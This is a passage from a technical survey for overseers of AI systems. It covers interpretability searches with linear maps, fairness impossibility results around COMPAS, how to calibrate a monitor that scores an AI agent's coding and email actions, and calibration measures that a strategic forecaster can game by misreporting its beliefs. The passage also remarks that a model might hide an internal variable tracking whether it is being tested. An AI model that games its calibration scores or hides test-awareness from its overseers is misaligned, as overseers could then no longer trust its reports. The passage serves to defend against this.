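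Some 2026 work restricts the map itself. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the map in advance, so the variables are activations kept from the original network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that never lengthen a vector. If neither an invertible linear map nor its inverse lengthens any vector, the map must be a rotation or a reflection, which excludes the recoding (c, t − c/2). However, *Parasite Features* includes a proof that, under stricter conditions, rotations can also connect unrelated directions.

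### How do large models store concepts?

Limiting the maps makes sense only if the limit suits the way networks store information. Linear maps are usually justified by the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network stores each concept along a direction, or in a flat subspace, of its activations. If an overseer knew that this held for a given variable, a thorough but unsuccessful search with linear maps would be evidence that the network lacks that variable. The overseer could trust a successful search only if they also knew that later layers read the variable from the subspace that stores it. As with gradients, what the evidence shows depends on what the overseer already knows about the model.

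Some evidence from large models supports the hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues that found linear representations of many concepts in LLaMA-2. It also cites studies that changed models' behaviour by adding a vector to their activations, but such steering is weak evidence on its own, because the false carry variable also relied on a direction that changed the output.

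The strongest version of the hypothesis, that every feature has its own separate direction, is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). For example, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and found that its average activations for the seven answers formed a loop. Moving the activations along the loop took the model's answer through the days in order, while moving them in a straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days.

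This counts against single directions more than against linear maps. A loop can lie in a flat subspace, and a linear map can isolate that subspace and swap one point on the loop for another. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a truly nonlinear way, although small recurrent networks do. But most of the searches they describe used only linear maps, which might have missed such a variable. So if an overseer uses linear maps to look for a variable that records whether the model is being tested, and finds none, the model may still have one.

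## Can a risk score be calibrated for every group and also err equally often?

Many overseers see only a score, such as a defendant's estimated chance of reoffending, without an explanation. They want the score to mean the same thing for every group and to err equally often in each, but a score generally cannot do both when base rates differ between groups.

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program that gives defendants in US courts a risk score. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts the dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score was calibrated, because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Both claims can be true, and two papers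 soon proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for both and also err equally often for both.

### Equally reliable flags

Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 paper concerns yes-or-no classifications. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who are truly positive. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, give Chouldechova's identity, which links PPV to the base rate p, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR):

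FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

In a group of N people, the classifier correctly flags N·p·(1 − FNR). It makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so the number of false positives is the product of these two quantities. Dividing that product by N·(1 − p), the number of people who are truly negative, gives the identity for the false positive rate.

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the identity implies that their false positive rates differ. Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in both groups.

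| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 100 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Truly negative | 900 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

A person who is truly negative is almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the second group as in the first. We could instead set the FPR to 5% in both groups and keep the FNR at 20%. The PPV would then be 64% in the first group and 87% in the second, so a flag would be more likely to be correct in the second group.

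A PPV of 1 is another exception, besides equal base rates and perfect prediction. The classifier then never flags anyone wrongly, so the FPR is 0 in both groups whatever their base rates. It can still miss positives, for example 20% in each group. Few real classifiers come close to a PPV of 1.

### The same conflict for scores

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem in 2016 for scores between 0 and 1. Their three requirements are calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups for truly positive people, and the same for truly negative people. If the groups' base rates differ, only a score that predicts perfectly meets all three.

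Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short geometric proof. If a score is calibrated within a group, its average there equals the base rate. The total score that negative people receive must therefore equal the total by which positive people fall short of 1. If a is the average score of negatives and b is the average shortfall of positives, then

(1 − p)·a = p·b.

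On a graph of b against a, this is a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p. The slope is 9 for a base rate of 10% and about 2.3 for a base rate of 30%. Two such lines with different slopes meet only at the origin, where both kinds of error are zero.

The proof uses only one consequence of calibration, that each group's average score equals its base rate, so relaxing calibration to this condition would not remove the conflict. Even nearly equal errors require accurate predictions when base rates differ. Suppose the base rates are 10% and 30%, positive people have the same average score in both groups, and the overseer allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the average scores of negative people. Positive people must then score at least 0.84 on average, which few predictions about human behaviour achieve.

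### How much unfairness must remain?

In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) measure the conflict for scores that are not perfectly fair in any respect. They assume only global calibration, meaning the score is calibrated when the groups are pooled, so it can still be too high for one group and too low for the other.

Let Y be the outcome, Z the score, and G a variable that is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other. Imbalance at an outcome is the difference in average score between the groups among people with that outcome. Miscalibration at a score is the difference in the share of positives between the groups among people with that score. Each difference gets a weight, which is the share of all people who have that outcome or score, multiplied by g(1 − g), where g is the fraction of them with G = 1. Let B be the weighted sum of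 the imbalances and C the weighted sum of the miscalibrations. Then

B + C = MSE · D, where D = P(G=1 | Y=1) − P(G=1 | Y=0).

MSE is the mean squared error of the score, and D is how much more common the first group is among positives than among negatives.

The proof uses the law of total covariance. When a population is divided into slices, the covariance of two quantities is their average covariance within slices plus the covariance of the slices' averages. Within a slice, the covariance of any quantity with G is the difference between the groups' averages times g(1 − g). So C is the average covariance of Y and G within scores, and B is the average covariance of Z and G within outcomes.

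1. Slice by score. Calibration makes the average outcome at each score equal to the score, so Cov(Y,G) = C + Cov(Z,G).
2. Slice by outcome. This gives Cov(Z,G) = B + Cov(E[Z|Y], E[G|Y]). Because Y has only two values, the last term equals Cov(Y,Z)·D.
3. For the same reason, Cov(Y,G) = Var(Y)·D. Calibration also makes Cov(Y,Z) equal to Var(Z).
4. Combining these gives B + C = (Var(Y) − Var(Z))·D. For a calibrated score, the difference in variances is the mean squared error.

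Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.3 and 0.1. The first group makes up 75% of positives and 43.75% of negatives, so D = 0.3125. With a mean squared error of 0.10, B + C is about 0.031. If the score is calibrated within each group, all of B + C is imbalance. Averaged with the same weights, scores in the first group are then about 13 points higher than scores in the second for people with the same outcome. Halving the error to 0.05 halves B + C and reduces the gap to about 7 points.

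The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows. If there is no imbalance or miscalibration, the left side is zero, so either the error or D must be zero.

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. This is true only of the net total, because the identity is signed and unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 0.5, and a score predicts the first group perfectly but gives everyone in the second 0.5. The score is calibrated within both groups, and the total is zero because D = 0. But positives score 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, while negatives score 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Giving everyone 0.5 would double the mean squared error but remove the imbalance. So a more accurate score can be less balanced, even though its total is no larger.

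Elzayn and Goldin trained four types of model on four standard datasets, including COMPAS, and varied the number of features. B + C closely followed the predicted line. Well-calibrated scores would have to do this, so the result mainly checks the estimates. Their tests of existing fairness methods are more informative. Methods that reduced either imbalance or miscalibration tended to increase the other, and they usually lowered accuracy, which raised the total. On COMPAS, a penalty on imbalance among positives reversed the imbalance among negatives.

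The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity. In one of their examples, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is 0.25 for outcomes in the lower half and 0.75 for those in the upper half. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper, and within each half, group membership doesn't depend on the exact outcome. The score is then calibrated and balanced for both groups, although their average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3. This works because the score perfectly predicts which half the outcome falls in and knowing the group adds no information beyond that, which is rarely true of real scores.

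### Allowing small differences

Bell and colleagues argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality. In the earlier example, the false positive rates of 2.2% and 8.6% differ by more than 5 percentage points. If the PPV in the second group rises from 0.80 to 0.85, its false positive rate falls to 6.1%, and the two groups are within 5 points of each other on all three measures. But a truly negative person in the second group is still 2.7 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the first, and ProPublica complained about this kind of ratio.

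In their experiments, Bell and colleagues therefore required each measure in one group to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times its value in the other. They used five datasets on exam results, student performance, loans, diabetes, and US census topics such as income and employment. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a grouping, they looked for a list of people to flag that met all three requirements, with 30% of the people on it flagged wrongly. They found such a list, at some size, for 29 of the 32 combinations.

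Low base rates made the task harder. No list size worked for a Ukrainian exam in German, where the base rates were 27.0% for rural students and 8.6% for urban ones. List sizes from 5% to 55% of the population worked for long travel times in the census data, where the base rates of racial groups differed by slightly more, up to 20.6 points, but were closer to 50%.

These results show that fair lists exist, but they don't show that a model can find them, because the search used the true outcomes, which a model has to predict. The ratio test is also more lenient for PPV than it looks. With base rates of 10% and 30% and an FNR of 20% in both groups, PPVs of 0.80 and 0.93 pass, and so do the resulting false positive rates of 2.2% and 2.6%. But 20% of flags are wrong in the first group and only 7% in the second.

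### Keeping calibration and one equal error

An overseer who insists on calibration can still try to equalise one kind of error across groups. Pleiss and colleagues do this by making the score worse for the group with the lower rate of that error. They replace the score with the group's base rate for a random share of its members, which preserves calibration.

For example, suppose positives have an average score of 0.6 in a group with a base rate of 30%, and 0.7 in a group with a base rate of 10%. Their average shortfalls from 1 are 0.4 and 0.3. Replacing a positive person's score in the second group with that group's base rate, 0.1, gives them a shortfall of 0.9. Replacing one in six of the second group's scores this way raises its average shortfall to 5/6 · 0.3 + 1/6 · 0.9 = 0.4, which matches the first group's. The change doesn't benefit anyone in the first group, and it also raises the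 average score of negatives in the second group.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method does better than theirs if the original scores cannot be improved. Their method sometimes fails, because a calibrated score cannot be less informative than the base rate. On COMPAS, they tried to give Black and white defendants who did not reoffend the same average score. This would have required a score for white defendants that was worse than giving each of them the group's base rate. They suggest that collecting better data on the group with the higher error would help more.

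An option that gives up less is to calibrate the score within each group but equalise error rates only for the decision made by applying a fixed cutoff to it, as Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) do in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*. They prove that a classifier can come from a calibrated score with cutoff c exactly when, in every group, at least a share c of flagged people are positive and less than a share c of unflagged people are.

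The earlier classifier with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20% in both groups meets this condition at a cutoff of 0.5. In the group with a base rate of 10%, we give flagged people a score of 0.64 and the others 0.023. In the group with a base rate of 30%, the scores are 0.87 and 0.083. Each score equals the share of positives among the people who receive it, so the score is calibrated, and the error rates at the cutoff are equal. The average scores of positives still differ between the groups, as the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues requires. The equal error rates also depend on the cutoff. If a judge flags only people with scores above 0.7, they flag nobody in the first group, and its false negative rate rises to 100%.

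Reich and Vijaykumar applied a more refined version to COMPAS and removed the difference in error rates at a cutoff of 0.54 while keeping the score calibrated. This is consistent with the failure that Pleiss and colleagues report, because they tried to equalise average scores rather than decisions. In a simulated lending problem, a lender using the most accurate score approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1% of those with less. With the adjusted score, the lender approved 72.7% of creditworthy applicants in each group, and its loss rose from 0.517 to 0.532 on the paper's scale. Leaving out sensitive features, a common alternative, lowered the approval rates to 60.3% and 51.8% and raised the loss to 0.591.

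### Changing the base rates

All these methods take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) instead considers people who choose whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, knowing that an algorithm will judge them. Complying has a private cost. A favourable decision is worth r, which the paper calls the stakes, and people get one with probability T if they comply and F if they don't. A person therefore complies if the cost is at most r·(T − F).

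The institution first equalises T and F across groups, randomising some decisions if necessary. It then adjusts r for each group until both groups comply at the same rate. This makes the base rates equal, so equal error rates no longer conflict with equal predictive values. Penn and Patty prove that such a design always exists in their model.

Suppose T = 0.8 and F = 0.2, and costs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 in one group and 1 in the other. With r = 1 for both, 73% of the first group and 34% of the second comply. To bring the second group up to 73%, the institution must raise that group's r to about 2.7, which makes the consequences of the same decision about 2.7 times as large for its members.

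The stakes must differ between groups when one group's costs are systematically higher, as in this example. They can be equal if the same share of both groups would comply at some positive cost threshold, because one value of r can then produce that threshold for everyone. The approach does not suit facts that incentives cannot change, such as a medical diagnosis or a past conviction. In criminal justice, it could mean different penalties for the same classification, which many people would consider a worse injustice than unequal error rates.

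### Broader impossibility claims

Smola and Smola (2026) prove that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify fairness if the groups' data differ, even if their base rates are the same. They represent the difference between the groups' data as a vector and each criterion as a direction. A criterion is satisfied if its direction is at right angles to the difference. A criterion that points along the difference itself therefore fails, even if every criterion on the list is satisfied.

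The theorem is correct, but it defines "fairness" as the two groups' data having identical distributions. The criterion that fails might only compare average ages, without involving the model's decisions. A finite checklist is also enough for a score with finitely many values. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, so comparing the groups at nine cutoffs among reoffenders and nine among everyone else would show whether the groups have the same score distribution within each outcome.

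Their result on approximate fairness is more useful to an overseer. For yes-or-no decisions, it limits the difference between the true and false positive rates in either group:

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates.

TPR is 1 − FNR, and the selection rate is the share of a group that gets flagged. In our example, TPR − FPR is 0.75 and the base rates differ by 0.2, so the two gaps must add up to at least 0.15. With equal error rates, the selection rates are 0.125 and 0.275, which differ by exactly 0.15. This conflict is separate from the one over COMPAS because it involves equal selection rates, not calibration.

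*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) shows that requiring equal average loss across groups can substantially raise overall loss when one group is harder to predict. If two groups of the same size have unavoidable error rates of 20% and 2%, the best overall error rate is 11%. Equalizing the rates raises the easier group's rate from 2% to at least 20% and doesn't help the harder group. The paper also claims that learning from finite data creates disparity even when a perfect rule exists. The supporting theorem shows that, in the worst case, the expected ratio of the groups' losses is at least 1/4. Equal losses have a ratio of 1, which also satisfies this bound, so the bound alone does not establish a disparity.

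### Does fairness require either property?

The conflict between the criteria would matter less if fairness did not require all of them. Calibration matters to the people who use the score. Elzayn and Goldin note that without calibration within groups, two people with the same score can have different true risks, so decisions based on the score are less justified for one group. Pleiss and colleagues add that a judge who knows this has a reason to consider race when reading the score.

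The case for equal error rates rests on what Elzayn and Goldin call horizontal equity, the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect should get the same treatment. Two defendants who will not reoffend are alike in that respect, so a higher score for one of them looks unjustified. But a judge cannot treat them alike on that basis, because nobody knows at the time of the decision which defendants will reoffend.

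The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that fairness does not require equal error rates. In a simple version of the argument, everyone holds a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, and an algorithm uses that number as its score. The coins in one room have a 30% chance of heads and those in another have a 10% chance. People whose coins land heads have an average score of 0.3 in the first room and 0.1 in the second, so the score is unbalanced. Yet each person's score is exactly what the evidence warrants, and it is hard to see who is treated unfairly. The score is also calibrated within each room, so the example does not count against calibration within groups as a requirement of fairness.

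The coin example assumes that the score uses all the relevant evidence, and real scores often don't. The score that predicted one group perfectly and gave everyone in the other 0.5 was calibrated for both. But if the developer had neglected to collect data on the second group, its members would have a legitimate complaint, so calibration is not enough for fairness. A gap in error rates is a good reason to check whether the score is less informative for one group, but it does not prove unfairness, because different base rates alone can produce it.

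### A monitor that covers two domains

The same mathematics applies to a monitor that scores an AI agent's actions. In an example with invented rates, the agent writes code and handles email equally often, and 1% of its coding actions and 0.1% of its email actions are harmful.

| | Coding | Email |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate if half of alerts are correct and FNR is 20% | 0.81% | 0.08% |
| Share of alerts that are correct if FPR is 0.5% and FNR is 20% | 62% | 14% |

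If alerts are equally reliable in both domains, the monitor wrongly flags harmless coding actions ten times as often as harmless email actions. If the error rates are equal, six out of seven email alerts are false. Reviewers who get used to dismissing email alerts may start to dismiss coding alerts too, even though most of those are correct.

The moral argument for equal error rates does not carry over to monitoring AI actions, since a harmless coding action isn't owed the same treatment as a harmless email. The overseer instead cares about how many harmful actions get through and whether reviewers interpret scores correctly. It is therefore reasonable to calibrate the monitor separately in each domain, show reviewers which domain an alert comes from, and accept unequal false positive rates. Calibrating on pooled data is not enough, because a score of 5% could be right on average while the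 true risk is 9% for coding and 1% for email.

The accounting identity is a poor summary for such a monitor. Because harmful actions are rare, it weights imbalance among harmless actions about 550 times as heavily as imbalance among harmful ones. If harmful emails scored 50 points lower on average than harmful code, the total would rise by only about 0.0002, even though the monitor might miss most of the harmful emails. The overseer should measure the false negative rate in each domain directly, which requires checking some actions that the monitor did not flag. These checks need only the monitor's decisions and the true outcomes, so they don't rely on feature rankings, which can change when a model is retrained. The choice of alert threshold in each domain is a separate question that depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

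## Can a calibration score make honest forecasting the best strategy?

An overseer can calculate how badly calibrated a series of forecasts is by comparing them with what happens. But if the forecaster's pay, reputation or training depends on that score, it may do better by misreporting the probabilities it believes. Theorems from 2024 to 2026 establish when a calibration measure can avoid creating this incentive to misreport. Older theorems show that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster may know nothing about the events it predicts.

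### How to cheat on calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a forecaster makes T forecasts of yes-or-no events. It reports the value p on n_p occasions, and a share p̂ of those events happen. Then

ECE = Σ (n_p/T)·|p̂ − p|,

where the sum runs over all the values the forecaster used.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three equal blocks of events. Suppose each block has 100 events. Those in the first block are fair coin flips, those in the second are certain not to happen, and those in the third are certain to happen. An honest forecaster reports 1/2 in the first block, 0 in the second and 1 in the third. The forecaster makes no error in the last two blocks, but the number of heads in the first differs from 50 by about 4 on average, so the expected ECE is about 4/300, or 0.013.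 This sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the total number of events.

A dishonest forecaster can get a score of zero. It also reports 1/2 throughout the first block, and then looks at the results. If there were 56 heads, it reports 1/2 for 12 events in the second block, although it knows they won't happen. It has then reported 1/2 for 112 events, and exactly 56 of them happened. Its forecasts are now perfectly calibrated, but anyone who relied on those 12 was misled. If there were too few heads in the first block, it does the same with events from the third block.

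Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, found similar gaps in all the standard calibration measures they examined. For smooth calibration error, which treats nearby forecast values as nearly the same, they prove that the gap appears on any sequence of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, so it does not depend on contrived sequences. Over T events, the honest forecaster's total error grows like √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep its total below a power of log T.

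### What a good measure should do

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | If the forecasts are calibrated, the expected error shrinks towards zero as the record grows |
| Soundness | If they are miscalibrated, the expected error stays above some positive number |
| Truthfulness | A forecaster who knows each event's probability minimises its expected error by reporting it |
| Decision guarantee | If the error is low, people who act on the forecasts do almost as well as they would have with the best constant forecast |

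Any two of completeness, soundness and truthfulness are easy to combine. A measure that gives everyone an error of zero is complete and truthful but not sound. Mean squared error, a proper scoring rule, is sound and truthful but not complete, because an honest forecaster of fair coin flips gets an error of 0.25 however long the record is. Smooth calibration error is complete and sound but not truthful.

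Haghtalab and colleagues came close to all three. Their measure includes each forecast with probability 1/2, calculates the smooth calibration error of the included forecasts, and averages over all possible selections. A forecaster can no longer cancel its past errors exactly, because it doesn't know which of them will count. In the three-block example, this sampling lowers the honest forecaster's average total error from about 4.0 to about 2.8 and raises the cheat's from 0 to about 2.1. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, for any process, the honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any strategy can achieve.

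### When people act on the forecasts

That measure offers no decision guarantee. Qiao and Zhao (2025) prove in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that no complete measure with such a guarantee can be even approximately truthful.

The proof uses a process whose probabilities converge to a single value. The first event has probability 0.5. After each event, the probability of the next one goes up if the event happened and down if it didn't, and each move is half the size of the one before. Suppose the first move is 0.005 and the first three outcomes are yes, no, no. The first four probabilities are then 0.5, 0.505, 0.5025 and 0.50125. The one probability below 0.50125 belonged to an event that happened, and the two above it belonged to events that didn't. The same pattern holds however long the process runs.

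A trader can buy or sell tickets at a price of 0.50125, and each ticket pays 1 if the event happens. The trader buys when the forecast is above the price and sells when it is below. With honest forecasts, all three trades lose money. Over T events, a trader with the corresponding price loses about T/2, so any measure with a decision guarantee must give the honest forecaster a total error proportional to T. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 gets a much lower error. The true probabilities are so close to 0.5 that these forecasts look like calibrated forecasts of fair coins, to which a complete measure must give a low error.

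This conflict matters less than its size suggests, because nobody can know the ruinous price until the events are over. At any price fixed in advance, the trader does best by following honest forecasts. The process also requires great precision, since the twentieth move is about half a million times smaller than the first. Qiao and Zhao show that small random noise in the true probabilities largely removes the conflict, provided the forecaster still knows the resulting values. If the noise spreads each probability over a range of width c, they give a measure with a decision guarantee that keeps the honest forecaster's error within a factor of about √log(1/c) of the best possible, plus a term that grows very slowly with T. If the events are independent, a constant factor is enough even without noise.

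A different incentive to lie remains despite the noise. U-calibration, an existing measure with a decision guarantee, is the most that any decision-maker loses by using the forecasts instead of the best constant forecast. Qiao and Zhao consider events of which half have probability 20% and half 80%. A forecaster who reports 40% and 60% instead has almost no expected U-calibration error, while an honest forecaster is penalized for sampling error.

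Suppose a ticket costs 0.3. With honest forecasts, the trader sells tickets for the unlikely events and buys tickets for the likely ones, earning 0.3 per event on average. With the overcautious forecasts, the trader always buys and earns 0.2. The best constant forecast also earns 0.2, so U-calibration registers no loss. Qiao and Zhao's own measure detects the excess caution. For each possible cutoff, it takes the events with forecasts below that cutoff and compares the sum of their forecasts with the number that happen. For 500 events with a forecast of 40%, the forecasts sum to 200, but only about 100 of the events happen.

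### Exact truthfulness is impossible in sequence

These results left open whether a measure could be exactly truthful, complete and sound if it offered no decision guarantee. Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can be all three when the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, even if all the events are independent. They note that Dewasurendra independently proved related results, which require the measure to be truthful for dependent events as well.

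The idea is easiest to see for a measure that ignores the order of events. Suppose there are n fair coin flips followed by n events that are certain to happen. There is a chance of 2⁻ⁿ that every coin comes up tails. For n = 10, that is 1 in 1,024. If it happens, an honest forecaster switches to reporting 1 and ends with these forecasts and outcomes:

| | Honest forecaster | Dishonest forecaster |
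|---|---|---|
| First 10 events | 1/2, none happen | 1/2, none happen |
| Last 10 events | 1, all happen | 1/2, all happen |
| ECE | 0.25 | 0 |

The honest forecaster looks poorly calibrated, because events it forecast at 1/2 never happened. The dishonest forecaster keeps reporting 1/2 and ends up looking perfectly calibrated. It reports honestly if any coin comes up heads, so this lie can only improve its score. Under ECE, the lie lowers the expected error by 0.25/1,024, or about 0.00024.

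A measure might depend on the order of events, so the general proof needs another step, called a hybrid argument.

1. Take two sources of forecast–outcome pairs. The calibrated source always pairs a forecast of 1/2 with a fair coin flip. The miscalibrated source is the same except that whenever the outcome is 1, the forecast is 1 too. Its forecasts of 1/2 are therefore always followed by 0.
2. By completeness and soundness, a long enough record from the miscalibrated source has a higher expected error than one from the calibrated source.
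3. Start with a record drawn entirely from the calibrated source, and switch its positions to the miscalibrated source one at a time, from first to last. The expected error ends higher than it began, so it must rise at some position m.
4. That switch changes only one thing. If the outcome at m is 1, the forecast there changes from 1/2 to 1. So for at least one particular history before m, a forecast of 1/2 has a lower expected error than a forecast of 1.
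5. Now build a forecasting problem in which that history can occur, event m is certain to happen, and all later events are fair coin flips. The honest forecast for event m is 1. A forecaster who reports 1/2 after that one history, and is honest otherwise, has a lower expected error than an honest one.

The paper also shows a limit on measures that are exactly truthful for every process, including ones with dependent events. Under such a measure, a forecaster who always gives a fair coin a 40% chance of heads can have at most 1.5 times the honest forecaster's expected error, however many flips there are. The measure therefore cannot bring the honest forecaster's error to zero while still penalising the forecaster who says 40%.

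### How small the gain from lying can be

The proof guarantees a gain only after one rare history. With fair coins, the gain is at least

4Δ/(T·2ᵀ),

where Δ is the difference between the expected errors of the two sources. For T = 100 this is about 3 × 10⁻³² times Δ. Versions with a less likely event in place of the coin give a higher minimum for long records, but it still shrinks exponentially.

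A tiny minimum does not by itself show that the conflict is tiny, since the gain under ECE is of order 1/√T. Gokul and colleagues therefore construct a measure that comes close to the minimum. For a chosen α between 0 and 1/2, it is

max(0, smooth calibration error − T^(−α)) + T^(−α) · mean squared error.

The first term ignores any error small enough to be sampling error, so an honest forecaster almost always scores zero on it and has no reason to adjust forecasts to reduce it. The second term is lowest on average for honest forecasts. The measure is complete and sound, and for long enough records the honest forecaster's expected error is at most 1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64) times the lowest achievable. With ε = 2α, this has the form 1 + exp(−Ω(T^(1−ε))), where Ω means "at least a constant times". If the formula applies at a million forecasts, lying with α = 1/4 can lower the expected error by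 at most about one part in six million.

In exchange, the measure is less sensitive to miscalibration. With α = 1/4 and 10,000 forecasts, the first term ignores errors up to 0.1. A forecaster whose reports are always 9 percentage points too high would usually get no penalty from the first term and only about 0.0008 extra from the second. A larger α lowers the threshold but weakens the guarantee of truthfulness.

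An overseer can often avoid this choice by using two measures. Honest forecasts minimize expected mean squared error, even over a sequence of forecasts, so the overseer can base the forecaster's reward on that error. The overseer can then use a calibration measure to diagnose problems, as long as the forecaster has nothing to gain from looking calibrated.

### Scoring forecasts as a batch

The forecaster in these examples cheats by reacting to earlier outcomes. It can't do this if it must submit all its forecasts before seeing any outcome, as a model does on a fixed test set. But ECE rewards dishonesty even then. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example with events whose probabilities are scattered between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster almost never repeats a value, so each p̂ is either 0 or 1 and the ECE is at least 1/3. Reporting 1/2 for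 every event brings the ECE close to zero on a large batch, even though these forecasts don't distinguish more likely events from less likely ones.

Grouping similar forecasts into bins reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Hartline and colleagues remove it with a measure that uses only two bins:

1. Choose a cutoff at random between 0 and 1, and divide the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
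2. In each bin, subtract the number of events that happened from the sum of the forecasts, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares, divide by T², and average over all possible cutoffs.

This measure is complete, sound and exactly truthful if the events are independent. If r_t is the forecast for an event with true probability p_t, the expected square for a bin is

(Σ(r_t − p_t))² + Σp_t(1 − p_t).

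The second sum is the variance of the number of events in the bin. Variances of independent events add, so the total over both bins is the same wherever the cutoff falls. The first part is zero for honest forecasts and can't be negative, so no lie can lower the expected error.

Suppose two patients have a 20% and an 80% chance of a disease. Each contributes a variance of 0.16, so an honest forecaster's expected squares add up to 0.32, whether or not the patients share a bin. Reporting 50% for both also gives 0.32. An ordinary binned measure divides each square by the number of forecasts in its bin, so the 50% forecasts would get half the error of honest forecasts in separate bins. Under the new measure, a forecaster gains nothing by reporting 50% for this pair, and does worse on average if the patients are drawn at random, because some samples will contain two low-risk or two high-risk patients.

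The argument fails when forecasts are made in sequence, because the forecaster can see how earlier events turned out before deciding which later events share their bin. In the three-block example, the cheating forecaster puts events that are certain to be zeros in the same bin as the coin flips exactly when too many flips have come up heads, so the errors in the bin cancel.

*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends exact truthfulness to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. For image classifiers tested on 100 categories, the relationship between a standard calibration error and predictive quality reversed when the number of bins changed from 5 to 2,000. The paper's truthful error, calculated separately for each category, kept the same trend. An overseer comparing models on a test set therefore has little reason to keep using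 ordinary ECE.

### A calibrated forecaster may know nothing

A truthful measure gives a knowledgeable forecaster a reason to be honest, but it doesn't show whether a forecaster is knowledgeable. Like the monitor that gave every action a 10% chance of harm, a forecaster can be calibrated just by reporting the base rate. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and a constant forecast of 50% is as well calibrated as forecasts that are always right. The constant forecast has a mean squared error of 0.25, while the forecasts that are always right have an error of 0.

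Reporting the base rate requires knowing it, but a forecaster can become calibrated with even less knowledge. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can become calibrated on any sequence of events without knowing anything about the process behind it. If the forecasts involve no randomness, an opponent who can predict them can make the event happen whenever the forecast is 1/2 or less and prevent it otherwise, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 1/2.

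Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If the opponent had to announce its plan first, including any randomness in it, the forecaster could keep the calibration error small by working out the probability of each event and reporting it, rounded to one of a fixed list of values. By the minimax theorem, a player in a finite game who can guarantee a result when the opponent's plan is known can also guarantee it without knowing the plan, by randomising. So there is a randomised forecasting method that keeps the calibration error small for every sequence of outcomes.

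Better tests don't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra recount a 2003 theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of events. Suppose such a test passes a forecaster who knows the true process with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever that process is. Then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever happens, by randomising its forecasts. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can treat it as a random choice among known tests, and the theorem applies to that random choice too.

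*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives a simple example of such a strategy. A forecaster passes if the observed sequence was more probable under its forecast than under a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is ten fair coin flips, which gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. The ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. It fails only if the sequence it picked occurs, so it passes with probability 1,023/1,024.

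In theory, unlimited data makes it possible to construct a test that rarely rejects the true process and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing on every sequence (Olszewski and Sandroni 2009, *A nonmanipulable test*). However, *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni 2008) proves that under any test that rarely rejects the truth, an ignorant forecaster can, with near certainty, postpone rejection for as many periods as it likes. Such a test therefore doesn't protect an overseer who must decide by a certain date.

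### When a test can detect knowledge

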